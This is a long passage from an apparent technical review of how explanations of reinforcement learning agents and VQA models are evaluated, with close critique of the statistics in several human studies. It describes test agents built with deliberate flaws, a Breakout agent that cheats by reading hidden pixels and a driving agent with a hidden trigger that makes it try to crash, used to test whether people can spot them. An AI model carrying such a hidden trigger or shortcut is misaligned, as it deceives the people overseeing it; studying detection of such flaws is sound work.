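The importance score has its own weakness, because it depends on the worst action, which a good agent would never take. If the Q-values are 20.7, 20.5 and −8, the score is 28.7 even though the agent has two good options. For *Ms. Pac-Man*, Septon and colleagues subtracted the second-highest Q-value instead, which would give 0.2. But that version gives a low score to states where one wrong move is fatal and several others are fine.

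### What a summary of extreme moments hides

If each of the 50 games lasted 1,000 steps, the five clips of 40 states would show 0.4% of the play, chosen because it was unusual. Someone watching the summary can't tell whether a narrow escape happened once or happens in every game. An agent that wanders aimlessly between escapes would look purposeful, because wandering gets a low score and is left out. Amir and Amir suggest that summaries should also convey how likely each situation is.

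A more serious problem is that importance depends on the agent's own Q-values. If an agent hasn't learned that ghosts are dangerous, its Q-values will probably differ little when one is near, and the summary may leave out the situations in which it plays worst. The agent in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that received no penalty for being caught might be an example. Summaries of two agents can also show quite different situations, which makes the agents hard to compare.

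An evaluator can check the importance score by making the agent take its highest-rated and lowest-rated actions in the same state and comparing the rewards that follow. If the score was 28.7 and the real difference is 3, the state wasn't important. Septon and colleagues mention another approach, which selects states that allow someone to reconstruct the policy. This suggests testing any summary by training a simple model on the clips alone and measuring how often it predicts the agent's actions elsewhere, with random clips of the same length as the baseline.

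### Asking for particular clips

In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) let users choose which clips of an agent to watch. They noticed that their agent for *Frogger*, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river, sometimes hopped backwards for no apparent reason. A user can ask for clips where the agent does this even though the road ahead is clear.

An expert first chooses yes-or-no descriptions, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car", and writes a program that applies them to every frame of the recorded play. Users then choose from drop-down menus how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. Amitai and colleagues had first let people type their requests freely, but requests such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log" were too vague to search for.

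ASQ-IT turns the menu choices into a formula in temporal logic, a language for describing the order of events. A request for clips in which a car goes from lane 1 to lane 4 and stays behind another car becomes:

lane 1 AND behind AND NEXT (behind UNTIL lane 4)

The program reads the recording forwards until it reaches a frame where a matching clip could end, then backwards from there to find where the clip starts. It repeats this through the rest of the recordings. The menus for the driving simulation allow 30,000 requests, and those for *Frogger* allow more than 10 billion.

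The results depend on the labels. The label "behind another car" is based on the positions of cars in the same lane, so it might apply even when the other car is too far ahead to affect the agent. An evaluator should check a sample of labelled frames by hand. If a search finds nothing, the behaviour may be rare, or the situation may not have come up in the recordings. Reporting how often the situation arose, and how often the agent then behaved as described, would help because a few matching clips can make an occasional mistake look like a habit.

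### Drawing a screen on which the agent acts differently

A counterfactual state answers the question "why not?" by showing a similar situation in which the agent would have taken another action. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, approach this like turning a picture of a horse into one of a zebra. Their categories are the agent's actions, so one category contains all the screens on which it goes left. They build the system in four steps:

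1. Run the agent and label each screen with the action it chose. Make some moves at random to reach more varied screens, but leave out the screens where this happened. Remove duplicates and keep an equal number of screens for each action.
2. Train a generator, a network that takes a screen and a target action and draws a new screen.
3. Train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish real screens from generated ones and to predict which action belongs to each. Reward the generator when its screens pass as real and the discriminator predicts the target action.
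4. Have the generator turn its new screen back into one for the original action, and penalise it for any difference from the original screen. This discourages needless changes.

The generator learns from the discriminator's guess about the agent and never from the agent itself, so its screens may not work. Huber and colleagues measure this and two kinds of closeness:

validity = screens on which the agent takes the target action / all generated screens

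proximity = 1 − total change in colour values / largest possible change

sparsity = unchanged colour values / all colour values

Validity ranged from 0.46 to 0.59 for three *Ms. Pac-Man* agents and was 0.53 and 0.70 for two *Space Invaders* agents. An earlier method by Olson and colleagues scored between 0.17 and 0.28. The improvement is large, but about half of the *Ms. Pac-Man* explanations were still false, because the agent did not take the predicted action. Anyone using the method should run each new screen through the agent and discard the failures. Without the cleaning in step 1, validity for one agent fell from 0.59 to 0.45.

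Proximity was at least 0.992 for both methods on every agent, which makes it almost useless for comparing them. If removing a ghost that covers 0.5% of the screen changed the colours there by 100 out of 255, proximity would still be 0.998. Counting the objects that changed would be more informative.

These agents also use the last four frames to detect movement, but the generator draws only one. Huber and colleagues copied that frame four times, so the agent's input showed no movement. Some changes of action might come from the missing movement rather than from what the generator drew. A simple control would be to freeze the original screen in the same way and check that the agent still takes its original action.

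### Playing on until the agent acts differently

A generated screen can show a position that the agent could never reach. RACCER avoids this by searching through real moves. Starting from the current state, it tries sequences of actions in the environment and builds a tree of the states they lead to. It keeps only the states where the agent takes the target action, then picks the one with the lowest sum of three costs:

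- Reachability is the number of actions it takes to get there, rescaled to between 0 and 1.
- Fidelity is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose that sequence itself. (This is narrower than faithfulness.)
- Stochastic uncertainty is 1 minus the share of simulations in which the agent takes the target action at the end. It matters where chance plays a part, for example if a tree can grow back and block a shot.

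Suppose one sequence has two actions, which the agent would choose with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and it works in 9 out of 10 simulations. If the maximum length is 20 actions, its costs are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, or 0.8 in total. Another sequence has six actions, each with a probability of 0.9, and works in 6 out of 10 simulations. Its costs are 0.3, 0.47 and 0.4, or 1.17 in total, so RACCER would show the state at the end of the first sequence. The paper gives each cost a weight of −1 but also says to pick the lowest total, so anyone implementing the method should check the signs.

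Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in the dragon game and in *Frozen Lake*, where an agent crosses a slippery grid. The last row of the table is calculated from the two above it.

| | Dragon game: GANterfactual-RL | Dragon game: RACCER | *Frozen Lake*: GANterfactual-RL | *Frozen Lake*: RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that got an answer | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
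| Answers that were valid | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Requests that got a valid answer | 58% | 75.4% | 46% | 80.75% |

RACCER has perfect validity because it discards every state that fails. The last row is a fairer comparison, and RACCER still does better. Most of the requests it couldn't answer were for actions that a well-trained agent would never take, including 72 of the 77 in *Frozen Lake*. However, Huber and colleagues designed their method for images, and the test environments were small grids.

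RACCER also had much better reachability, at 0.13 and 0.15 compared with 0.98 and 1.0. These scores are a poor measure of how far away the generated states were, because any state the search didn't find within 20 actions got the worst possible score, whether it was 21 actions away or impossible to reach.

The two methods explain different things about an agent. At the *Ms. Pac-Man* junction, GANterfactual-RL might erase the ghost on the right and show that the agent would then go right, which would be evidence that the ghost was keeping it away. RACCER can't erase a ghost, but it might show that after going left and eating the power pill, the agent would turn around and chase the ghost. That helps predict what the agent will do next, but the position has changed too much by then to show which feature of the original made the agent go left.

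### Copying the agent with a decision tree

A stand-in policy is a simple model that imitates the agent and is easier to read. To fit a decision tree, a researcher records the agent's states and actions over a set of episodes (1,000 in *ReShap*). A program then looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates the actions, such as whether the spacecraft in *Lunar Lander* is falling faster than a certain speed. It repeats this within each branch, and each final branch predicts the most common action there. In one *ReShap* tree, a spacecraft fires its main engine if it is falling fast enough and isn't rotating too far one way.

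There are two ways to score the copy. Agreement is the share of states in which it picks the same action as the agent. Return is how much reward it earns when it plays by itself, often as a percentage of the agent's. For one *Lunar Lander* agent, the two measures ranked the copies in opposite orders:

| Copy | Agreement with the agent | Share of the agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
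| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

Logistic regression gives each action a score by adding up weighted features. A copy can agree with the agent in most states and still fail, because some mistakes do far more harm than others. If a copy agrees 78% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only an 8% chance of matching ten actions in a row. After a mistake, it may also reach states that the agent never visited, where it has no examples to imitate.

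*ReShap* treats return as the main measure and agreement as secondary. That makes sense for someone who wants to use the copy in place of the agent, but agreement seems more important when the copy is meant to explain the agent. The logistic regression earned almost twice the agent's return, so it plays better than the agent, and its weights would give a misleading picture of how the agent plays. An evaluator should start with agreement, measure it on new episodes, and report it separately for states where the choice of action matters most.

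A copy's agreement with the agent also needs to be compared with a baseline that always picks the agent's most common action. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, one of the *ReShap* agents took the same action throughout, so a decision tree with no splits matched it perfectly.

The *ReShap* trees are cut to three levels of questions to fit on a page, but the published scores are for the full trees, so they don't show how well the shortened trees imitate the agent. For the Atari games, the questions use 16 numbers computed by a neural network. One question is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and nobody knows what any of these numbers represent.

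### Causal graphs and written summaries

Causal explanations are meant to connect an action to its eventual purpose. Madumal and colleagues (2020) start with a graph, drawn by a person, of how the important quantities in a game affect each other. In a strategy game, building barracks might allow more soldiers, who might destroy more enemy buildings. A program learns the strength of each link from recorded play. It then explains an action by following the links from that action to the reward, and explains why the agent didn't do something else by comparing the two actions' paths.

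*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, by Lu, Zhao and colleagues, presents a method that learns the causes instead of having a person specify them. The method is for agents with several types of reward. It looks for a small number of factors that don't overlap and are sufficient to account for the agent's actions or rewards.

A causal graph can describe the game correctly but still misrepresent why the agent acts. Barracks may lead to soldiers, but an agent could build them only because it always does so at that point. An evaluator would have to break the link, for example by making soldiers useless, and see whether the agent stops building barracks once it has had time to detect the change, or keeps building them as an agent with a fixed habit would.

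Language models can turn any of these explanations into prose. *ReShap* uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe a path through a decision tree, with instructions to give a reason that makes sense in the game. In its *Ms. Pac-Man* example, the model correctly follows the path's three questions and reports that the agent took the predicted action in 99.7% of the recorded states in that branch. It then writes that the agent regards this as a "high-certainty scenario", which the percentage doesn't support. An agent that rates two actions at 20.7 and 20.6 will pick the first every time, although it has almost no preference between them. A claim about certainty would need the agent's own Q-values or action probabilities, which the tree doesn't contain.

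## Running human studies of agent explanations

An explanation can pass technical checks and still not help anyone. People may misread it, or learn just as much from watching the agent play. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers give people a task, such as picking out a faulty agent or naming the goal an agent is pursuing. Most of the agents in the studies below play small games, and the participants are mainly students and online workers.

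### Spotting a flawed agent

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus and colleagues trained two *Breakout* agents to copy an expert agent's moves. One agent's screen had a few extra pixels at the top that encoded the expert's most likely move, so this agent could cheat by reading them. The other agent's extra pixels were random, so it had to follow the game. The researchers could not tell the two agents apart by watching them play.

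Thirty-one students judged which of two agents had the more robust strategy. They first watched plain videos of both agents, then the same videos with saliency maps. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Answer | Plain videos | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent with random pixels (correct) | 11 | 18 |
| The cheating agent | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

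The maps probably helped, but the evidence is weak. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some people may have changed their minds just because they looked again. A control group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how many people do this. Even with the maps, only 18 of the 26 people who picked an agent were right, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

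The flaw was also unusually easy to see because it consisted of coloured dots that had no place in the game. Once the maps highlighted the dots, 21 of the 31 students named them as the cheating agent's main source of information. Real flaws are often less visible. If a *Pong* agent followed the computer's paddle instead of the ball, its map would highlight that paddle, and most viewers would find this sensible.

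Amitai and colleagues used a simulated car with a flaw that appeared only in certain situations. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning had to work out what triggered the change. Eight could search for clips with ASQ-IT, and the other five could watch up to 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

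Participants watched two example videos and suggested possible triggers, then used their system to check them and gave a final answer. They scored 3 points for the exact trigger, 2 for listing it among several suggestions, and 1 for a partly correct trigger.

| System | First suggestions | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 1, 1, 2, 0, 1, 0, 0, 3 (average 1.0) | 3, 1, 3, 1, 1, 0, 3, 3 (average 1.9) |
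| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 3, 2, 2, 1, 2 (average 2.0) | 1, 1, 3, 1, 1 (average 1.4) |

The sample is far too small to establish the clear advantage that Amitai and colleagues see for ASQ-IT. Four of the eight ASQ-IT users found the exact trigger, compared with one of the other five. If the system made no difference, dividing the same 13 people at random would favour ASQ-IT by at least that much about 32% of the time. A study would need roughly 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 50% and 20%.

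The scoring also exaggerates the contrast. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS-DIV users started with 2 points. The final question allowed only one answer, so nobody could score 2 on it, and these users had to rise to 3 or fall to 1 or below. The ASQ-IT users started lower and had more room to improve.

The interviews are more informative than the scores. Each participant thought aloud for about 45 minutes, and the recordings suggest why searching might help. One ASQ-IT user searched for clips of the car in lane 2 and above another car, then above another car in any lane, then in lane 2 alone, which is a sensible way to separate the two conditions. People with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had to wait for a relevant clip to appear, and three of the five abandoned the correct trigger for a vaguer one.

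It is unclear whether other users would benefit. In a separate study, Amitai and colleagues asked 40 members of the public to match ASQ-IT searches with clips and descriptions, and about 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions. This shows that lay people can learn to use the menus, but not that they could use them to find a fault.

### Predicting and describing what an agent does

Anderson and colleagues ran a much larger laboratory study, with 124 people at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. In their strategy game, the agent attacked one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. To prevent leakage, they had participants predict the target before seeing the agent's choice or any explanation. One group saw only the game, the second also saw saliency maps, the third also saw reward bars, and the fourth saw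 the game with both.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its choices. The researchers scored the descriptions against four basic ideas, with small bonuses and deductions for details. People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than people who saw only the game (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, the benefit was clearer for reward bars (p = 0.012) than for saliency maps (p = 0.086).

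Participants also seemed to learn different things from the two explanations. Eight people noticed that the agent had an exaggerated fear of harming friendly units, and all eight had seen the reward bars. Fifteen noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, and 10 of them had seen the saliency maps. The second result is weak because about half of all participants saw the maps.

Some of the benefit of the bars may have come from the instructions. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. But the instructions described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, which is a large hint. The researchers could have given everyone that description and shown the bars to only some participants.

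The predictions were less encouraging, and they depended heavily on the situation:

| Decision points | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of the group that saw only the game were right |
| 10 and 12 | No group did better than the 25% expected from guessing |
| 6, 9 and 11 | The group with both explanations did worst, and the group with only the game did best |

An explanation can't add much when most people already know the answer, so including easy questions mainly makes the explanation's effect harder to detect. A trial run with people who see no explanation would identify the easy questions in advance.

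Anderson and colleagues suspect that people with both explanations had too much to take in at points 6, 9 and 11. At point 6, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health, which someone who had seen only the game could guess. Some people with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen and so rejected the obvious answer.

The pattern could still be due to chance. If explanations made no difference, the group with both would come last and the group with neither would come first at about one decision point in 12. The chance of this happening at three or more of 14 points is about 10%, treating the points as independent. The timing data are stronger evidence of overload. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, versus 10 for the other three groups combined. At every decision point, the extra time they took was also greater than the extra time for maps and the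 extra time for bars added together.

More information helped at point 10, though. Everyone who saw only the reward bars got this decision wrong, but some people who also saw the saliency maps got it right by noticing that the agent was paying attention to its own health. These opposite effects would cancel out in an average over all 14 decisions. Researchers should decide before the study which situations they expect to be obvious, surprising or complicated, and report the results for each kind separately.

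Anderson and colleagues assigned whole sessions, rather than individual people, to conditions, so a clearer tutorial or a chatty participant in one session could affect several people in the same condition. Their analysis treated all 124 participants as independent, which probably made the p-values slightly too low.

### Judging what an agent prefers

Septon and colleagues tested whether people could tell which rewards an agent prioritised. For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and changing lanes, participants chose the one with higher priority or answered that neither had priority, so guessing would be right a third of the time. After exclusions, 127 online workers judged four driving agents and 159 judged three *Ms. Pac-Man* agents.

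The study showed people scenes from the agent's play, picked either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, and tested each kind of selection with and without reward bars. The bars improved accuracy in both games. HIGHLIGHTS improved it only in *Ms. Pac-Man*, and only for people who saw no bars. On average, people who saw bars did about equally well whichever way the scenes were picked.

Those averages include some hard cases. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and one *Ms. Pac-Man* agent valued blue ghosts only slightly more than normal pills. The table shows how many people identified these preferences correctly.

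| Scenes | Speed over lane changes | Blue ghosts over normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random, no bars | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS, no bars | 26% | 30% |
| Random, with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS, with bars | 55% | 31% |

HIGHLIGHTS seems to help here even when people have the bars. However, Septon and colleagues picked out these cases from a larger set of comparisons, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide. For the driving agent, they were 41–69% with HIGHLIGHTS and bars and 34–54% with random scenes and bars. No group in the *Ms. Pac-Man* column beat guessing. Reward bars mostly didn't reveal a close preference in these cases, although the averages alone might suggest they would.

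Reward bars had an advantage in this study because they display almost exactly what the questions ask about. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have been too well suited to the task. The *Ms. Pac-Man* answer key added to this advantage, because the researchers judged each agent's preferences from its games and its Q-values, which the bars chart. A participant could score well by reading the bars correctly, even if they were a poor guide to how the agent played. An answer key based only on behaviour, such as which item the agent goes for when two are equally close, would be a better test.

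People without bars also watched short videos, while people with bars saw still images. The bars did better despite this difference. They might have done even better with videos, or the videos might have distracted people.

Huber and colleagues gave online workers a similar task to test GANterfactual-RL, which alters a game screen so that the agent would act differently. For each of three *Ms. Pac-Man* agents, participants saw five scenes and chose up to two objects that mattered most to the agent's strategy. They scored a point if they chose the right object and no others except Pac-Man. Two of the groups had a slider under each scene that gradually turned it into the altered version.

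| Group | People | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 30 | 0.80 |
| Scenes with an older counterfactual method | 28 | 1.18 |
| Scenes with GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

GANterfactual-RL did significantly better than both alternatives. However, each group started with 30 people, and the researchers removed anyone who never looked at a counterfactual, wrote nonsense or finished far too quickly. The first rule could not remove anyone from the group that had no counterfactuals, and removing careless people from only some groups raises those groups' averages. If all seven people removed from the GANterfactual-RL group had scored zero, its average would have been about 1.27, which is still well above 0.80. Even so, researchers should report results for everyone they recruited as well as for the people they kept.

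Understanding the agents' strategies did not help people choose between them. Huber and colleagues also asked participants which of two agents should play for them, to score more points or to survive longer, and found no significant differences between the groups. They suggest that people also needed to know the game well. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, an aggressive agent can earn more points by eating blue ghosts, but many people assume that the agent that survives longer will score more.

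After the strategy task, people who had seen only the scenes were significantly more satisfied than people who had used the older counterfactual method (p = 0.004). The researchers expected GANterfactual-RL to satisfy people more than scenes alone and tested only for a difference in that direction, which gave a p-value of 0.996. They report that people were not more satisfied, but a one-sided p-value so close to 1 means that the result went strongly the other way. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.008, so people were probably less satisfied with GANterfactual-RL than with scenes alone, even though it helped them more.

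Huber and colleagues compare their participants' scores, which they put at 50% of the maximum, with about 60% for reward decomposition in the study by Septon and colleagues. This comparison ignores guessing. There are 21 ways to choose one or two objects from their list of six, and only two of them earn the point, so random choices would score about 10%. Random choices in the other study would score 33%. One way to adjust for this is

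adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

The average counterfactual score of 1.65 out of 3 is 55%, which becomes (0.55 − 0.095) / 0.905, or 50%, after correcting for chance. The 60% for reward decomposition becomes (0.60 − 0.333) / 0.667, or 40%, so the order reverses. Raw scores from different studies therefore can't rank explanations. The corrected scores don't prove that counterfactuals are better either, because the agents, questions and people were different.

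Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in their game about shooting a dragon. They recruited 153 people online and kept the 121 who passed attention checks. For each of two agents, participants studied 10 situations with counterfactuals, then predicted the agent's action in 10 new situations without counterfactuals, which avoids leakage.

People who had seen RACCER's explanations made correct predictions 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for GANterfactual-RL (p = 0.0185). The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either method helped. RACCER could even have scored higher because GANterfactual-RL's screens misled people, since many of them are false or impossible in this game.

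Participants then chose which agent they would use to keep costs down and which to finish quickly. RACCER's group chose correctly in 53.2% of 126 answers, and the other group in 58.6% of 116. Guessing between two agents would give 50% on average, and with this few answers it could have produced either score. Yet participants rated RACCER's explanations as significantly more useful, detailed and complete. Those ratings alone would not have shown that RACCER's users could barely tell the two agents apart.

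### Identifying the agent's goal

In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) ran an early survey of whether people can identify an agent's goal. They trained one agent to eat all the food in a small Pac-Man maze and another to hunt the ghost. Their explanation method groups positions that the agent is likely to move between and picks out a "strategic state" that many of its routes pass through. They compared this method with diagrams of the rules in a decision tree.

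The analysis covered 32 responses from people with technical backgrounds, after the removal of five that looked like duplicates. Each participant answered 10 questions about each type of explanation, choosing "eat", "hunt" or "unclear". Participants were significantly more accurate with strategic states (p = 0.01), and answered "unclear" less than 5% of the time with them, compared with more than 25% for the decision-tree diagrams.

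The "unclear" option makes accuracy scores harder to interpret. Suppose people are right 80% of the time when they choose an answer, with either explanation. If they say "unclear" 5% of the time with one explanation and 25% with the other, and this counts as a wrong answer, their scores will be 76% and 60%. The gap would come entirely from how often they said "unclear". A study that offers this option should report how often people used it and how accurate they were when they didn't.

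Two such different goals are also easy to distinguish. One picture of Pac-Man chasing the ghost might be enough.

Towers and colleagues made the task harder by using four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life. They recruited 100 English speakers online. Each answered four questions about each of four explanation methods, which gave 400 answers per method.

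| Explanation | Right answers | Accuracy | People with at least 3 of 4 right | Answers given confidently | Felt understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar training episode | 213 | 53.0% | 44 | 271 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards for the next 40 steps | 140 | 34.9% | 9 | 180 | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 115 | 28.7% | 8 | 220 | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 91 | 22.5% | 5 | 188 | 3.23 |

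(The published counts and percentages differ slightly. "Confidently" combines "confident" and "very confident".)

Guessing would be right 25% of the time on average, but a group of guessers will rarely score exactly 25%. For 400 independent guesses, the margin of error is

standard error = √(0.25 × 0.75 / 400) = 0.0217

95% margin = 1.96 × 0.0217 = 0.042

So guessing would usually give a score between 20.8% and 29.2%. The scores for the next action and for SARFA fall within this range, while the scores for the video and the expected rewards are above it.

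This calculation assumes that all 400 answers are independent, but they came from only 100 people. Someone who misunderstands an explanation will probably get several of its questions wrong. The results for the video method fit this. The table below compares the distribution implied by the published figures with the one expected from 400 independent answers of the same overall accuracy.

| Right answers out of 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
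|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the study | 9 | 24 | 23 | 33 | 11 |
| Expected if independent | 5 | 22 | 37 | 28 | 8 |

More people are at the extremes, and fewer in the middle, than if the answers were independent. The variance is about 1.36 times what independent answers would give, so the margin should be about 1.17 times as wide (the square root of 1.36). If answers about the other methods were as closely related, the margin at chance level would grow from 4.2 to about 5 points. In the worst case, each person's four answers would carry no more information than one, and the margin would be 8.5 points. The 34.9% for expected rewards would then be just above the upper limit of 33.5%.

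Repeated questions also make the answers dependent on each other. The researchers built all their questions from 20 game screens and used one agent for each goal, so a few unusually clear screens, or one agent with distinctive habits, could affect many of the answers. A statistical model that allows for differences among people and among questions would handle this better than pooling all the answers.

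The score for expected rewards also depends on one easy goal. People identified the agent trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time because its expected rewards had a minus sign. Each goal accounted for about 100 of the 400 answers, so the other three goals had about 140 − 50.5 = 89.5 right answers out of 300, or 29.8%. For 300 independent guesses, the upper limit is 29.9% (25% plus a margin of 4.9 points), so people's results on these three goals, where no minus sign helped them, were consistent with guessing.

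The sentence about the next action also had one high score, 46.5% for the agent trying to survive. This seems to come partly from a habit of answering "survive", which people chose 144 times out of 400 for this method. If they had chosen it equally often whatever they saw, they would still have been right about 36% of the time for this agent. Such a habit can't raise the overall score, because the study used every goal equally often, but it can make an explanation look good for one goal. An evaluator should therefore check how often people chose each answer.

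For SARFA, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people systematically misread the maps because the things people consider important differ from those the network relies on. That may be right, but if the most popular answer were random for each goal, it would still be wrong for all four about 32% of the time.

People were overconfident with every method. After reading the agent's next action, they gave 220 confident answers, and only about 28% of those were right. Accuracy generally rose with confidence only for the video. People's sense of understanding was also a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated their understanding almost as high with the next-action sentence as with the video, but were barely half as accurate. The expected rewards ranked second for accuracy and last for understanding.

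The video is the only clear success, but the study doesn't show whether it worked because it was a similar training episode. Any clip of the same agent playing might have been just as useful. A group that watched randomly chosen clips would have tested this. Among other changes, Towers and colleagues would ask more questions about each method, describe the explanations more clearly and add attention checks throughout.

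### Judging an update and deciding who should play

Users of an agent may also have to decide whether a new version is better than the old one. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this with an agent that collects coloured balls and avoids lava on a small grid. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected moves they disagreed with. The program then searched a set of pre-trained policies and picked one that best matched their corrections. The researchers told participants that the new policy could be better or worse than the old one.

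One group only received a notice that the agent had changed. The other three watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. They differed in the board they saw:

- The same board on which they had just corrected the agent
- A board chosen at random
- The board on which the two policies' scores differed most

People who saw the board with the largest difference were significantly better at recognising whether an update had helped or harmed the agent. They were also less inclined to assume that their feedback had improved it. This is useful because a designer would probably replay the board the user has just corrected, where a change may look like an improvement even if the agent now does worse elsewhere.

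Showing only the largest difference can mislead, though. Suppose the new policy scores 1 point more than the old one on 17 of 18 boards and 8 points less on the last. It is better by an average of (17 − 8) / 18 = 0.5 points, but the demonstration would show only the board where it does much worse. Someone deploying a robot may still want to see its worst failure, but someone who cares about average performance would need several boards or a note on how typical this one is.

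The group that received only a notice could not reject an update, so it has no choices to compare with those of the other groups. Letting these people accept or reject the update without seeing it would have shown how often they assume that feedback helps. Participants' corrections and choices also determined which updates they saw later, so one group could have faced more harmful updates than another. Reporting accuracy separately for helpful and harmful updates is therefore important, because a person who accepts every update will seem good at judging them if most are helpful.

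After the five rounds, participants decided whether they or the agent should play the next game, with a bonus that depended on the score. This measures reliance much better than a trust questionnaire because a bad decision costs people money. But handing over control is the right decision only if the agent would outscore that person. Solomon and colleagues had everyone play three practice games at the start, and scores from such games could give a rough estimate of how well each person would have done alone.

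## Showing where a visual question answering model looks, and scoring the result

A VQA model can answer correctly by using the wrong part of the image, or none of it. Researchers draw heat maps to find such cases. But a heat map can highlight the right object even when the model didn't use it, so researchers need to test the maps too.

### Making the maps

The simplest map shows the model's own attention weights. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) explained a 2017 model that divides the image into a 14 × 14 grid, so its attention map has 196 weights.

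They also turned these weights into object-level maps. In one version, they used labelled boxes that people had drawn around objects, and displayed the five with the highest average attention. In another, a second network outlined the objects. Both are easier to read than a grid, but they add information that the model may not have. A box labelled "skateboard" suggests that the model recognised a skateboard, when it may only have given weight to that part of the image. The outlines have a similar problem, because the network that draws them plays no part in answering the question.

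Some models work with objects from the start. UpDn, a 2018 model that appears in much of the research below, receives a list of regions from an object detector and gives each region an attention weight, so its attention map is already at the object level.

Grad-CAM works on models with or without an attention layer. It uses gradients, which measure how much an output would change if a number inside the network changed slightly. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the feature maps in a late layer of the image network. Each feature map is a grid of numbers for how strongly one learned feature responds at each position. For an answer with score y:

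αₖ = (1/Z) × sum over positions (i, j) of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, sum over k of αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Aₖ is the k-th feature map, Z is the number of positions, and αₖ is the average gradient for that feature map. Suppose the question is "Is it raining?" and the answer is "yes". One feature responds to umbrellas, with a weight of 0.5, and another responds to blue sky, with a weight of −0.4, though real features rarely have such clear meanings. A region where the two features have values of 4 and 0 scores 0.5 × 4 = 2. A region with values of 1 and 3 would score 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, which the formula replaces with 0. The map therefore doesn't distinguish a region that counts against "yes", like this one with blue sky, from a region that has no effect.

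A Grad-CAM map depends on which answer it explains, unlike an attention map. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked a model for the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" highlighted the red base and the map for "yellow" highlighted the yellow cap. An evaluator should therefore check whether a map explains the answer the model gave or the correct one.

### Why attention weights need not show the cause

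Attention weights always add up to 1, so some image regions receive weight even if the model ignores the image. The layers after the attention layer can disregard the weighted blend of regions and answer from the question alone. For example, a model that answers "no" to "Is it raining?" for almost any photograph still produces an attention map, which may well highlight the sky.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tested this on UpDn by masking image regions and measuring the change in the answer's score. The size of this change had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the attention weights, compared with 0.48 for a gradient-based measure similar to Grad-CAM. (A rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from −1 to 1.)

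*Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023) cites contrary evidence from experiments on UpDn with a different dataset, GQA, in which attention was among the most faithful methods and Grad-CAM did poorly. The dataset and implementation details evidently matter, so neither result justifies trusting one kind of map on a new model. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024) favors methods that change the input, which it describes, in its review of earlier experiments, as the most faithful of the three.

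A different kind of test changes the model's attention. Alipour and colleagues let people draw a new attention map, which the model multiplied into its image features before answering again. If the answer changes, attention can affect it. But the original weights may not be the reason for the original answer, since a hand-drawn map can be unlike any the model would produce.

Current vision-language models have many attention layers, and *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that the deep layers often focus on the right evidence even when the model answers incorrectly. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) gives examples of this from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using images such as altered flags and animals with an unusual number of legs. The model attended to the altered details, but its answers followed what it had memorised about the normal versions.

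In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), measures of attention had almost no correlation with correctness in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. Selecting the attention heads that contributed most to the output didn't help much, as they accounted for at most 8% of the variation. The models still needed their attention to answer. For example, a model may have to look at a truck to name its type, but it can still get the type wrong.

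### Agreement with people

One way to score a map is to compare it with where people look. Das, Agrawal and colleagues showed online workers a blurred image, a question and its answer to collect this data (*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, 2016). The workers rubbed the image with the mouse to sharpen only the regions someone else would need to answer the question. Other people then answered 78.7% of the questions correctly from the partly sharpened images, compared with 80.0% from the originals, so the workers had sharpened nearly everything needed to answer. The dataset, VQA-HAT, covers about 60,000 questions.

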